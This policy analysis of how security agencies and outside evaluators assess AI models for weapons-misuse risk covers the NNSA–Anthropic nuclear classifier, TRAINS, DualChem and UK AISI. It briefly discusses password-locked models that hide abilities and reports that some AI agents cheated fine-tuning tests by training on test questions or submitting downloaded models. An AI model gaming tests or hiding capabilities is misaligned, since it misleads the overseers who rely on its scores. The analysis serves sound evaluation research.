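Fellowships add a few more people. In June 2026, Horizon launched its AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced technical and policy specialists in federal offices quickly. Such schemes can lose good candidates, as an older federal programme, the Presidential Management Fellows, did. OPM selected the finalists centrally, but over the ten years before the programme ended in 2025, on average half of them never got a federal job. Agencies paid a fee for each finalist they hired, and some finalists probably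 took other jobs while they waited.

### Training the staff they already have

Most of these obstacles don't apply to an agency's existing hackers and weapons scientists. They are citizens with clearances, they have accepted government pay, and few of them are likely to own a large stake in an AI company. Teaching them machine learning could be faster than recruiting a specialist and waiting a year for the paperwork.

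Most official training aims to make staff better users of AI. NSPM-11 calls for a curriculum that teaches national-security staff to use AI systems and keeps them informed about what the latest models can and cannot do. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is changing its training for new and existing employees to make AI and data management part of ordinary jobs, according to *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* (Novelly, 2026). But someone who wants to learn elicitation has to run many tests, read the transcripts and have an expert point out what they missed.

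The Institute for Law & AI suggests sending government employees to technology companies for a year or two. This could be the best training available for a future misuse assessor, who would learn from people who build the models. But the company might learn how the agency tests its products, and the employee might not come back. Someone with a Top Secret clearance, weapons knowledge and a year at an AI company would be worth far more to private employers than before, and the agency that paid for the training may not be able to raise their salary.

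A security specialist could probably learn to run and improve tests this way much sooner than they could learn to manage a large training project. Agencies will still depend heavily on people who learned to manage such projects elsewhere.

### Contracting the work out

Contractors and federally funded research centres set their own salaries, and many of their staff already have clearances, so an agency can avoid several of the obstacles to hiring by contracting out the work. LawAI recommends "zero-hour" arrangements, in which experts stay on retainer until the government needs them. It also favours umbrella contracts with several firms, which let agencies order work quickly. These contracts take a long time to set up, so an agency has to start well before it needs them.

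An agency that buys model testing from a contractor still has to judge the results. Suppose a contractor reports that a model failed every task in a biological weapons test. The agency's biologists can check whether the tasks were realistic, but they may not know to ask how many attempts the model had, whether the software kept the model's reasoning, or whether anyone looked for partial refusals. A contractor on a fixed fee also saves money by stopping early, and a low score gives the customer no obvious reason to complain. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise argues that the government will struggle to evaluate the performance of defence AI and manage its risks without its own experts.

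Drafts of the 2027 defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon's civilian purchasing staff to maintain their AI literacy. People in critical purchasing roles would have to demonstrate their skills, and completing a course would not be sufficient proof. But the Pentagon would decide what counts as AI literacy, and a purchasing officer could meet a modest standard without being able to recognise when testers have failed to draw out a model's full capabilities.

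An agency can check a contractor's work by having a second contractor test the same model. If the first gets a score of 10% and the second gets 60%, the first has probably missed something, unless the second exploited a flaw in the test. Two low scores are less informative, because both contractors may have made the same mistake.

A more demanding check would use a password-locked model like those Greenblatt and colleagues built, which hides its ability unless the prompt contains a secret word. The agency could train one, give it to a contractor without mentioning the lock, and see how much of the hidden ability the contractor recovers. Failure would be a clear warning, but success would not prove that the contractor is good enough, because an artificial lock may be easier to get past than the obstacles in a real model. The agency would still need a few staff who can train the locked model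 and interpret the result.

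## Bringing security knowledge to machine learning evaluators

An agency that can't hire enough machine learning experts can instead share its security knowledge with experts who work elsewhere. AI companies already buy unclassified domain expertise. For its 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had the consultancy Deloitte write questions about biological weapons and grade the plans people wrote with the model's help. Anthropic could not buy what governments keep secret, such as where a foreign weapons programme went wrong. Governments have to decide how much of that knowledge to share, and in what form.

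### Ways across the secrecy boundary

A weapons laboratory may know from classified records that most attempts to build a certain weapon fail at one obscure step. An outside evaluator who doesn't know this will probably spread the tests over every step in textbooks.

The laboratory could tell a few of the evaluator's staff about the step if they have security clearances, which can take a year or more to get. They could then build a test around it and run the model themselves. But the test would be classified too, so they would need a secure computer able to run the model. They also couldn't tell uncleared colleagues why they had dropped one task and spent a month on another. Suitable computers are becoming easier to find. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service for Secret/Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. Restricted Data is the legal category that includes nuclear weapon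 designs. The NNSA presented the service as a modernisation project, and it is unclear whether anyone will test models on it.

The laboratory's scientists could instead write a harmless problem that is hard for the same reason as the real step, and give it to evaluators with an answer key. The evaluators could then test models on it as often as they liked, with any scaffold. But they would not know why the scientists chose it, so if a model solved it by an unexpected route, they couldn't tell whether that route would work on the real weapon. The choice of problems can also reveal which steps matter, for example if 40 questions are about the same one. Scientists who worry about this may obscure the difficult part, which makes the test worse.

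The evaluators could also run the model and send its answers to the laboratory, which returns a score for each. This leaves elicitation to the people who are good at it. They can see whether a new scaffold raises the scores, but they do not learn why an answer failed.

Marks can leak secrets as well. A yes-or-no mark carries at most one bit of information, so 20 marks could in principle identify one possibility among about a million (2^20). A developer who used the marks as rewards in reinforcement learning might train the secret into the model without anyone stating it. The laboratory therefore has a reason to limit how many marks it gives, but good elicitation takes many attempts.

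The laboratory reveals least if it tests the model itself and reports only a verdict. But the machine learning specialists then cannot tell whether a verdict of "low risk" came from a good test or from one run with a broken tool.

| Channel | What crosses the boundary | What the evaluators lose | Closest public example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff | Whatever those people may know | Open discussion with uncleared colleagues | A GCHQ official who led UK AISI |
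| Tests by domain experts | Questions and an answer key | The reasons for choosing them | DualChem, a chemistry benchmark |
| Unclassified guidance | A list of warning signs | The secrets behind the list | The NNSA's nuclear risk indicators |
| Graded answers | A mark for each answer | The explanation of a bad mark | The NNSA's checks on Anthropic's classifier |
| A verdict | An overall finding | Any way to check the test | The NNSA's summaries of its Claude tests |

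### The NNSA and Anthropic

The best-documented case combines several of these channels. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began testing Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-tier model, to see whether it would help people make nuclear weapons. They worked in a Top Secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic prepared the models for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services.

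The NNSA's experts were red-teaming, which means trying to make a system do what it should not. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company ran no nuclear tests of its own, and the NNSA shared "only high-level metrics and guidance", which Anthropic does not publish. Anthropic's engineers would have had trouble telling from such a summary whether a test had underestimated their model.

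The law gives companies another reason to leave testing models for nuclear risks to the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person never saw a classified document. CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* considers what this doctrine could mean for AI and describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public sources, after which the government classified the work. A company that got a similar design from its own model might not be able to share it legally.

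After a year of red-teaming, the partners began building a safeguard. The NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much the way a spam filter sorts email.

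Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate test prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the test prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process. Anthropic describes the gap between a security agency and a private company as a harder problem than the technical work.

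The NNSA therefore supplied the secret knowledge and judged the results, while Anthropic supplied the model and did the engineering. The case shows that the NNSA has people who can question a model expertly and turn classified knowledge into something a company can use, but not that they could elicit a model's full abilities on their own. The public accounts mention no scaffolds, token budgets or fine-tuning on the NNSA's side. With an open-weight model from China, the NNSA would not have a company's engineers to help.

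### What 96% accuracy leaves out

The classifier labelled 96.2% of the test prompts correctly. It raised no false alarms and caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that it labelled the remaining 5.2% as benign.

If misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, then about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a set of 300, only about 81 would have been harmless. The absence of false alarms among them is encouraging, but by the usual 95% standard, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%.

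That uncertainty matters because real attempts are rare. Suppose Claude's users have a million conversations on nuclear topics, and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would be a real attempt. Its overall accuracy would be about 99%, higher than in the test, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

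The classifier did produce false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. It flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running, but their prompts were deliberately worrying, whereas a real attacker would try to sound like a student or an engineer.

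The test compared the classifier's labels with the NNSA's, so the accuracy figure also does not measure uplift. It would have been the same however much or little Claude could help a weapons programme.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as security theatre. Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Phillips's student design partly answers this by showing that someone can assemble a sensitive document from public facts. But a design on paper is far from a bomb, which also requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Khlaaf may be right that there was little danger to begin with. The best evidence would be the NNSA's red-teaming results, which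 remain secret.

The partnership also depended on politics. In February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because of a dispute over how the Pentagon could use it. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that Claude was available at the time across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people. The Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. It is unclear whether the testing for nuclear risks continued. Anthropic's September 2026 system card has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risks, although the two sides could be continuing the work without mentioning it there.

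### TRAINS

TRAINS, the interagency taskforce set up in November 2024, has a broader scope than the NNSA's arrangement with Anthropic, which covered one company and one kind of weapon. It deals with nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST lists its first members as the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

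The members contribute subject expertise and technical infrastructure, develop test methods together, and conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming. This arrangement could remove one difficulty that Anthropic and the NNSA faced, because a government evaluator with the right clearance can discuss a secret with a weapons scientist without involving a company.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) states that the centre will test the companies' models in classified environments, but NIST says only that its agreements with the companies "support" such testing.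 NIST has not said how many of the evaluations were classified or how many involved other agencies.

Neither announcement explains who elicits the models' abilities or who grades the answers. The word "feedback" suggests that the centre runs most tests and the other agencies comment on them. But the taskforce could also be more integrated, with Livermore's chemists writing the tasks and grading every answer.

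If a weapons scientist writes the tasks, an experienced evaluator runs the model, and the two read the transcripts together, each can catch the other's mistakes. A poor setup at one agency could go unnoticed if each agency instead tests its own subject on its own computers and sends in a score. NIST could clarify which arrangement is used, without revealing any tasks, by stating for each evaluation which agency wrote the tasks, which ran the model and which graded the answers.

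The Federation of American Scientists wants to use federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres could also help bring security knowledge to machine learning evaluators, because a weapons expert and a model specialist could work there together on the same test.

### A chemistry test made to order

DualChem, a benchmark released in October 2026, shows in more detail how CAISSI divides work with an outside evaluator. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data sets for AI, made it under a research agreement with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale then assembled 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

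Scale tested about 30 frontier models. On average they answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. The models often identified a question as potentially harmful and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern.

In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), Scale favours a division of labour in which it builds the benchmarks and runs the tests, while the government supplies subject expertise and interprets the results. Scale sells this service, so it has an interest in presenting the arrangement as an example for others to follow. Still, the arrangement means that people who test models for a living do the elicitation, and Scale keeps the questions from developers.

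It is less clear how much secret knowledge reached the test. Scale could learn almost nothing about where real chemical weapons programmes fail from the government's choice of chemistry. If government weapons chemists also helped to choose the 600 questions, the benchmark could be much more informative than its public description suggests. Otherwise, it may test chemistry well but be a poor test of the steps where attackers get stuck. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, but a model's accuracy on questions does not measure that directly.

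The process was also slow. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, 20 months before the first benchmark came out.

### Britain's shared staff

Britain has moved people as well as tests between its security agencies and its testing institute. In September 2025, Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director of UK AISI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the institute confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked about it. Beaumont had been in government since 2007. According to the official biography, *Interim Director*, Beaumont's GCHQ job included overseeing work to understand AI threats, and Beaumont had also led an unnamed AI research laboratory. If that laboratory was at GCHQ, the agency probably had some research skill of its own.

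A director from GCHQ would know which of its specialists to consult and what they were allowed to share. This is useful even if the director never reveals a secret, because an institute that builds the wrong test may only need a suggestion to try another. But staff would have to trust the suggestion without seeing the evidence for it. Beaumont was appointed to lead the institute, so the appointment does not show whether GCHQ's own staff can elicit a frontier model's capabilities.

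Beaumont, a senior official, returned to GCHQ in the summer of 2026 after running one of the world's largest groups of model testers for most of a year, so knowledge may have passed both ways between GCHQ and the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the new director is Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser and company founder who helped to set up the institute.

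UK AISI has several ties to the national security community, so the link does not depend on one person. Its advertisement for a permanent director made engagement with that community part of the job. The institute works with Dstl and, according to Transformer, has a partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. In Transformer's view, UK AISI also has more influence across its government than the American centre has. However, no public document sets out which body writes the tasks in these partnerships or which grades the answers. UK AISI's published methods suggest that it does most of the elicitation itself.

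British knowledge can also reach the AI companies. In 2025, Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied partly on analysis from UK AISI and its American counterpart. A warning from a chemist at Porton Down might therefore pass through UK AISI before it reached the engineers who could act on it, and each organisation might have to remove some detail before passing it on.

### When the two kinds of expert misunderstand each other

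Even without secrecy, knowledge gets lost between weapons experts and model specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains several examples. In one, three chemistry experts rated from 0 to 4 how much Mythos 5.1 could help with a catastrophic attack. Two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third scored it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

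The third expert may have had higher standards, tried a harder scenario or used the model badly. A machine learning specialist could investigate by reading the transcripts and rerunning the scenario with better prompts. If an agency had employed only the third expert and passed on only the verdict, everyone would have heard that the model was harmless.

If a model fails at a hard synthesis because its search tool was broken, a chemist who expected it to fail may not check the tool, while a machine learning specialist might spot the fault at once but not know whether the synthesis matters.

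The division of labour is harder than it looks because good prompting takes subject knowledge. Anthropic asked its STEM fellows, who have scientific training, to use Mythos 5.1 to design a dangerous agent. The fellows found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers. The model also made errors, including quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and yields that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught these errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. An evaluator working from a weapons laboratory's fixed list of questions can't ask the follow-up questions that the laboratory's scientists would.

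Automatic grading can go wrong in a similar way. One of Anthropic's tests asks models to design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic acknowledges that the grader may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus, and it plans to stop using the test. More elicitation would not have helped, because a better scaffold would only have helped the model satisfy a faulty grader.

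A model specialist can also run an excellent test that measures the wrong thing. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used "creative biology" questions from SecureBio as a rough guide to whether a model could help develop new biological weapons. Models appeared to have passed the level SecureBio's researchers expected of human experts, but Anthropic could not say what score would be dangerous. A team could spend months raising that score without learning whether the model removes an obstacle that attackers face.

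Thresholds can get distorted between the threat analysis and the test. In a trial with Claude Opus 4, small groups wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that a fivefold uplift would add significant risk. But the group without Claude scored 25% on average, so even a perfect score from the group with Claude would have been only a fourfold uplift. The analysis's alternative threshold, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant the difference between the two groups' scores. The group with Claude scored 63%, about 2.5 times the control group's result. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, so the unreachable threshold probably did no harm, but a less cautious tester could have used it to declare the model safe.

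The obvious remedy is to have the two kinds of expert work together, and Anthropic has tried something close to it. In a 16-hour exercise, Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with specialists in using language models. Their task was to protect crops against an imaginary engineered version of a fungus that attacks rice. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists.

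The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The plant specialists still noticed things that the model missed, including a conflict between several resistance genes that act on connected pathways.

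Five teams are too few to support firm conclusions, and a crop disease is very different from a classified weapons problem. Every team had a language model specialist, so there is no way to tell from the exercise how much the pairing added. An agency could find out cheaply by giving all its weapons scientists the model, pairing only half of them with a specialist, and comparing what each group gets from the model.

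## Which shortage is harder to remove

Pairing weapons scientists with model specialists only works for an organisation that has both. Security agencies are short of machine learning skill, and outside evaluators are short of security knowledge. Nobody seems to have compared the two shortages directly, so any answer has to be inferred from the evidence about each. The machine learning shortage is probably harder to remove for cyber and biological assessments, while the shortage of security knowledge is probably harder to remove for nuclear ones.

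People tend to stress different obstacles depending on which side they have worked on. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the LawAI report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, stresses slow government hiring, while Anthropic had the most trouble with the boundary between a company and a security agency.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) casts doubt on whether the NSA has much of a shortage. The article describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models. It also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

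If this is right, the NSA is stronger than its public record suggests. But "only" is too strong, since the Commerce Department's testing centre also examines top models. The article also gives no test results. In its main example, AI companies told the NSA about their progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and the NSA apparently did not discover this through its own testing.

### How quickly each kind of knowledge dates

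A chemist who learned in 1990 why a certain step fails can still write a good test of that step, but knowledge of particular models goes out of date within months. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) measured one form of this by having AI agents improve scaffolds for one model and then using the same scaffolds with two other models. Only part of the improvement carried over.

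An agency that closes its machine learning gap has to keep its staff's expertise current. Twenty good recruits in 2026 will not be a good team in 2028 unless they have worked with the newer models in between. By contrast, a briefing from a weapons scientist may be useful to an evaluator for many years.

The best reply is that the principles of good measurement still apply when models change. Someone with the habits that UK AISI's elicitation protocol recommends needs regular practice with new models, but does not have to learn testing from scratch for each one.

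Weapons knowledge can also disappear. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if nuclear weapons designers had no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. They estimated in a newspaper article that year (*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*) that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling fast.

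Knowledge of hacking goes out of date quickly, as machine learning knowledge does, because defenders repair the flaws that attackers rely on. The speed at which machine learning knowledge ages is therefore a good reason to think the machine learning shortage is harder to remove for nuclear and chemical weapons, but a weaker one for hacking.

### What the law closes off

Anyone with a computer and some money can learn machine learning from published papers and open-weight models. But the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design, so an uncleared evaluator cannot study it, however talented or well funded. For nuclear weapons, the shortage of domain knowledge therefore looks much harder to remove than the shortage of machine learning expertise.

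But an evaluator may not need many people who know the secrets. Two or three cleared staff could steer a team towards the right steps, and the NNSA gave Anthropic a usable list of warning signs without clearing its engineers. A good deal of information about weapons is also public. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the 1995 study, how a student found a mistakenly declassified report on weapons development on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. By the late 1980s, enough was public for an illustrated coffee-table book about bomb design. An uncleared reader still can't tell which published details are right or which matter most.

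Machine learning is also less open than it looks because, as IFP points out, competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about frontier models secret. An agency can read about how researchers fine-tuned a small model, but it may never learn how OpenAI trained its latest model unless it hires someone who worked on it or the company agrees to explain.

Governments control the legal barrier, since they decide whom to clear, how quickly, and what to declassify. They have much less control over what AI companies pay or how often new models come out. A determined government could probably give ten evaluators access to nuclear secrets sooner than it could build a team that understands frontier training.

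### Who else is hiring

AI companies can outbid a government for machine learning specialists, whereas a nuclear weapons designer has very few lawful employers. The agencies should therefore find it easier to keep their weapons experts than to recruit and keep machine learning specialists.

However, a profession with few employers also has few members. One designer whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, and no more than 80 at the peak around 1976. An evaluator can't expect to recruit one by advertising. The weapons laboratories have to agree to lend somebody, and they may not be able to spare anyone. There are far more machine learning specialists, so an agency that needs 20 could probably find them if it solved the problems of pay, shares and clearances.

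The argument also applies mainly to nuclear weapons. Biologists can work for drug companies, chemists for manufacturers and hackers for security firms. UK AISI and SecureBio have hired or worked with such people without waiting for a weapons laboratory to release them. In these fields, the agencies' shortage of machine learning expertise is therefore the harder one to remove, because evaluators can hire people with much of the subject knowledge they need.

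### Skills that people learn only by doing

MacKenzie and Spinardi's study is mostly about tacit knowledge, skill that people have but can't fully write down, like riding a bicycle. Their interviewees said a new weapons designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic." Even with a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet Union needed four years to build its copy, although much of that time went into creating an atomic industry.

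MacKenzie also gives reasons to be sceptical. Some of the designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so they had an interest in stressing how much their work depended on judgement. They also worked on sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones leave more room for error. Every other country's first nuclear test seems to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if only an apprentice of an experienced designer can build a working bomb.

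Even with access to the classified documents, an evaluator would lack some of the designers' know-how. An attacker following an AI model's instructions would lack it too, so part of the evaluator's job is to judge how much of it the model could replace. Someone who has never done the work is poorly qualified to judge that.

The nearest equivalent in machine learning is probably the ability to tell whether the data, the settings or the software is at fault when a training run stops improving. Greenblatt and colleagues had trouble getting a standard training method to work even though they knew what their model could do. People mostly learn to recognise such faults by causing them in their own training runs.

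Beginners in machine learning can learn much faster than nuclear weapons designers, because they can try again often, while a designer might wait years for a single full test. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to ten hours on one processor for each attempt to fine-tune a small model, which cost at most about $30. A beginner could make a hundred such attempts for about $3,000.

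Experience with large training runs is hard to get because a run can cost millions of dollars and only a few people ever manage one. Practice on small models teaches some of the same judgement, but it is unclear how much. An apprenticeship of a year or two might be enough to learn elicitation and ordinary fine-tuning, but learning to run a test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss would take longer and require an employer with a great deal of computing power.

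Agency staff need to run a model to develop a feel for it, and they have had trouble getting even that ordinary practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a chip shortage had hampered the CIA, the NSA and other agencies in testing or using the newest models on classified cloud networks. The NSA's experiments with Mythos, which Defense One described in August, suggest that at least some of its staff have since had more practice.

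### Errors that nobody notices

A shortage is harder to remove when it makes its own effects hard to notice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that most AI risk evaluations are biased towards underestimating the worst case. An agency that is weak at eliciting models' capabilities will see low scores, conclude that the models are safe and see no need to hire anyone better.

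The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports a review of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own safety tests. The review found quality problems, including refusals and faults in how the models used tools. Even one of the world's most experienced testing bodies had these problems in its tests, and a newer team that reads only the final scores would probably miss many more.

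Assessors with a wrong threat model, meaning a mistaken idea of who would attack and how, can raise the alarm about an implausible attack or overlook a plausible one. If a false alarm delays a product, the company will soon complain, and someone may correct the mistake. An overlooked attack prompts no complaint and makes the product look safe, as a failed elicitation does.

Leaving an attack out of the threat model may be the hardest mistake of all to find. An attack that nobody thought of leaves no trace in the transcripts, so a reviewer would need to know about it already, perhaps from secret sources. Even a careful reviewer can miss it without the right clearance. Bad elicitation is also easy to overlook, but it does leave evidence in the transcripts, and a competent outsider can find it fairly easily by rereading them or rerunning the test.

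This makes outside review, which the Federation of American Scientists wants for the NSA's tests, especially valuable to the agencies. A few model specialists with permission to read the transcripts could catch many of the elicitation errors without joining an agency permanently.

### What AI agents can take over

AI agents now do much of the engineering behind a test, which could shrink the agencies' shortage of machine learning expertise without any hiring. Ursekar and colleagues gave agents a simple scaffold and let them rewrite its prompts, tools and code. The agents could run up to 100 evaluations on practice tasks and another 100 on a second set of tasks, for which they saw only an overall score. The researchers then scored the final scaffold on tasks the agents had never seen.

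They measured the gain as a share of the improvement still possible:

g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

On questions about business documents, Claude Opus 5 achieved a gain of 0.67 from a starting score of 34.1%, which gives a new score of about 78%. The table lists the new score for the best result on each task, calculated the same way, and the best score from five ready-made scaffolds that anyone could have used instead.

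| Task | Starting scaffold | Best scaffold improved by an agent | Best ready-made scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about business documents | 34% | 78% | 73% |
| Research in a fixed collection of texts | 46% | 76% | 70% |
| Command-line work | 24% | 45% | 61% |
| Multi-step questions for an assistant | 0% | 45% | 51% |

The starting scaffold for the last task was deliberately useless. On two of the four tasks, an inexperienced tester would have done better by choosing the right ready-made scaffold than by asking an agent to improve a poor one. The agents also improved weak scaffolds far more than strong ones. Automation may therefore help a poor testing team become adequate more than it helps a good team draw out the last of a model's ability. Newer models were generally better at improving scaffolds, so this limit may not last.

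Other automatic methods also produce sizeable gains. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports one that raised scores from 53% to 62% on one set of agent tasks and from 40% to 50% on another. But an average may not reflect the results on the difficult tasks, which matter most in a misuse assessment.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) looked at this with small open-weight models. On a test of predicting criminal charges, an automatically improved scaffold put a small model 16 points ahead of a much larger one when each had a single attempt. With 64 attempts each, the larger model led 60% to 56%. The improved scaffold mostly made the small model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On hard questions that required searching for several facts, none of the 40 scaffolds from one automatic search let the small model overtake the larger one.

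There were exceptions, such as a question about a film's producer. The original scaffold never found the necessary article in 128 attempts, while the improved one found it in 125 and answered correctly in 122. An agency that relied on automatic tools would therefore make some real discoveries, but it couldn't assume the tools had found everything a determined attacker would.

Agents can also fine-tune models, though less well than expert teams. In Rank and colleagues' tests, the best agent raised the average score of four small models from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the versions their developers had trained averaged 51.1%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the original models' score to 18.1%, so a better prompt could have produced much of the agent's gain.

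On narrow targets, however, an agent sometimes beat the developer. One trained a Google model to use software tools correctly 89% of the time, against 67% for Google's own version. A misuse assessor usually cares about narrow gains, since an attacker doesn't need the model to be good at unrelated tasks such as creative writing. The best score more than doubled between Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents tested date from March 2026 or earlier, so current models would probably do considerably better.

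Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by handing in a finished model they had downloaded. A weapons laboratory that asked an agent to fine-tune a model and accepted its score could report a dangerous new ability that did not exist, so it would still need someone who knows how to check the agent's work.

Writing the tests is harder to automate. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked coding assistants to build tests for 20 ordinary AI agents, such as travel planners. When the assistants had no guidance on evaluation, only 30% of their tests ran and gave meaningful results at the first attempt. They often planned a sensible way to judge answers but then wrote code that only counted keywords. With written instructions, templates and up-to-date technical documents, the success rate rose to 65%.

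This suggests that people can write down more of an evaluator's craft than of a weapons designer's. But a third of the tests failed, and a test for a travel planner is much easier to design than one for a weapons programme. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which studies agents that build cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks, identifies the main difficulty as judging the quality of the result, which often takes human expertise and knowledge of the subject. METR likewise found that none of the AI-designed evaluations it considered in November were good enough to use.

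So far, automation seems to narrow the agencies' gap more than the evaluators'. An agent can build a scaffold for a weapons scientist overnight, but it can't give an uncleared evaluator the contents of a classified archive. As the engineering gets easier, choosing the right threat and checking the answers will become a larger share of the work.

The agencies may not get the full benefit of AI agents, because a team on a closed network can use only the agents installed there. Attackers, including novices, can use the same tools, which raises the standard of elicitation that assessors need to reach.

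### How the answer changes with the weapon

Which shortage is harder to remove depends on how much of the important knowledge is secret and how easily testers can check a result. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the arguments above, not a measurement.

| Field | Role of secret knowledge | Checking a model's answer | Shortage that is probably harder to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
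| Nuclear | Very large | Needs cleared experts | Evaluators' security knowledge |
| Chemical | Moderate to large | Needs chemists, sometimes a laboratory | Roughly equal |
| Biological | Moderate | Needs biologists and slow laboratory work | Agencies' machine learning skill |
| Cyber | Small for common attacks, large for state operations | Often automatic | Agencies' machine learning skill |

Even an excellent evaluator can't fully assess nuclear misuse without access to secrets. IFP expects the American testing centre to develop its nuclear, chemical and biological tests with partners such as the Energy and Homeland Security Departments. The weapons laboratories could greatly improve their own tests with only a small group of model specialists, and AI agents can do more and more of that group's routine work.

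The answer is less clear for chemical weapons. Much of the chemistry is public, and Scale assembled 600 questions with help from ordinary experts. But governments know things that a chemist in industry does not, such as why past weapons programmes failed and which groups are trying to make weapons now. Without that information, an evaluator could write a good chemistry test that covers the wrong steps.

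In biology, universities and companies employ many of the relevant scientists, so evaluators can get most of the expertise they need without a security clearance. The more serious gaps are in measuring how much a model helps someone with lab work, which takes slow trials with real people, and in training models to show what they could do. Classified information about particular groups or old weapons programmes would help an agency choose which threats to assess, but not work out why a fine-tuning run had failed.

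Cyber assessments depend most on machine learning skill because small changes to scaffolds and token budgets can greatly affect the result. Private security firms employ many skilled hackers, and a tester can often see immediately whether an attack worked, so the NSA's hackers can learn from each attempt. The NSA is therefore closer to removing its shortage than the weapons laboratories are, but it also has to keep up with the models that change fastest.

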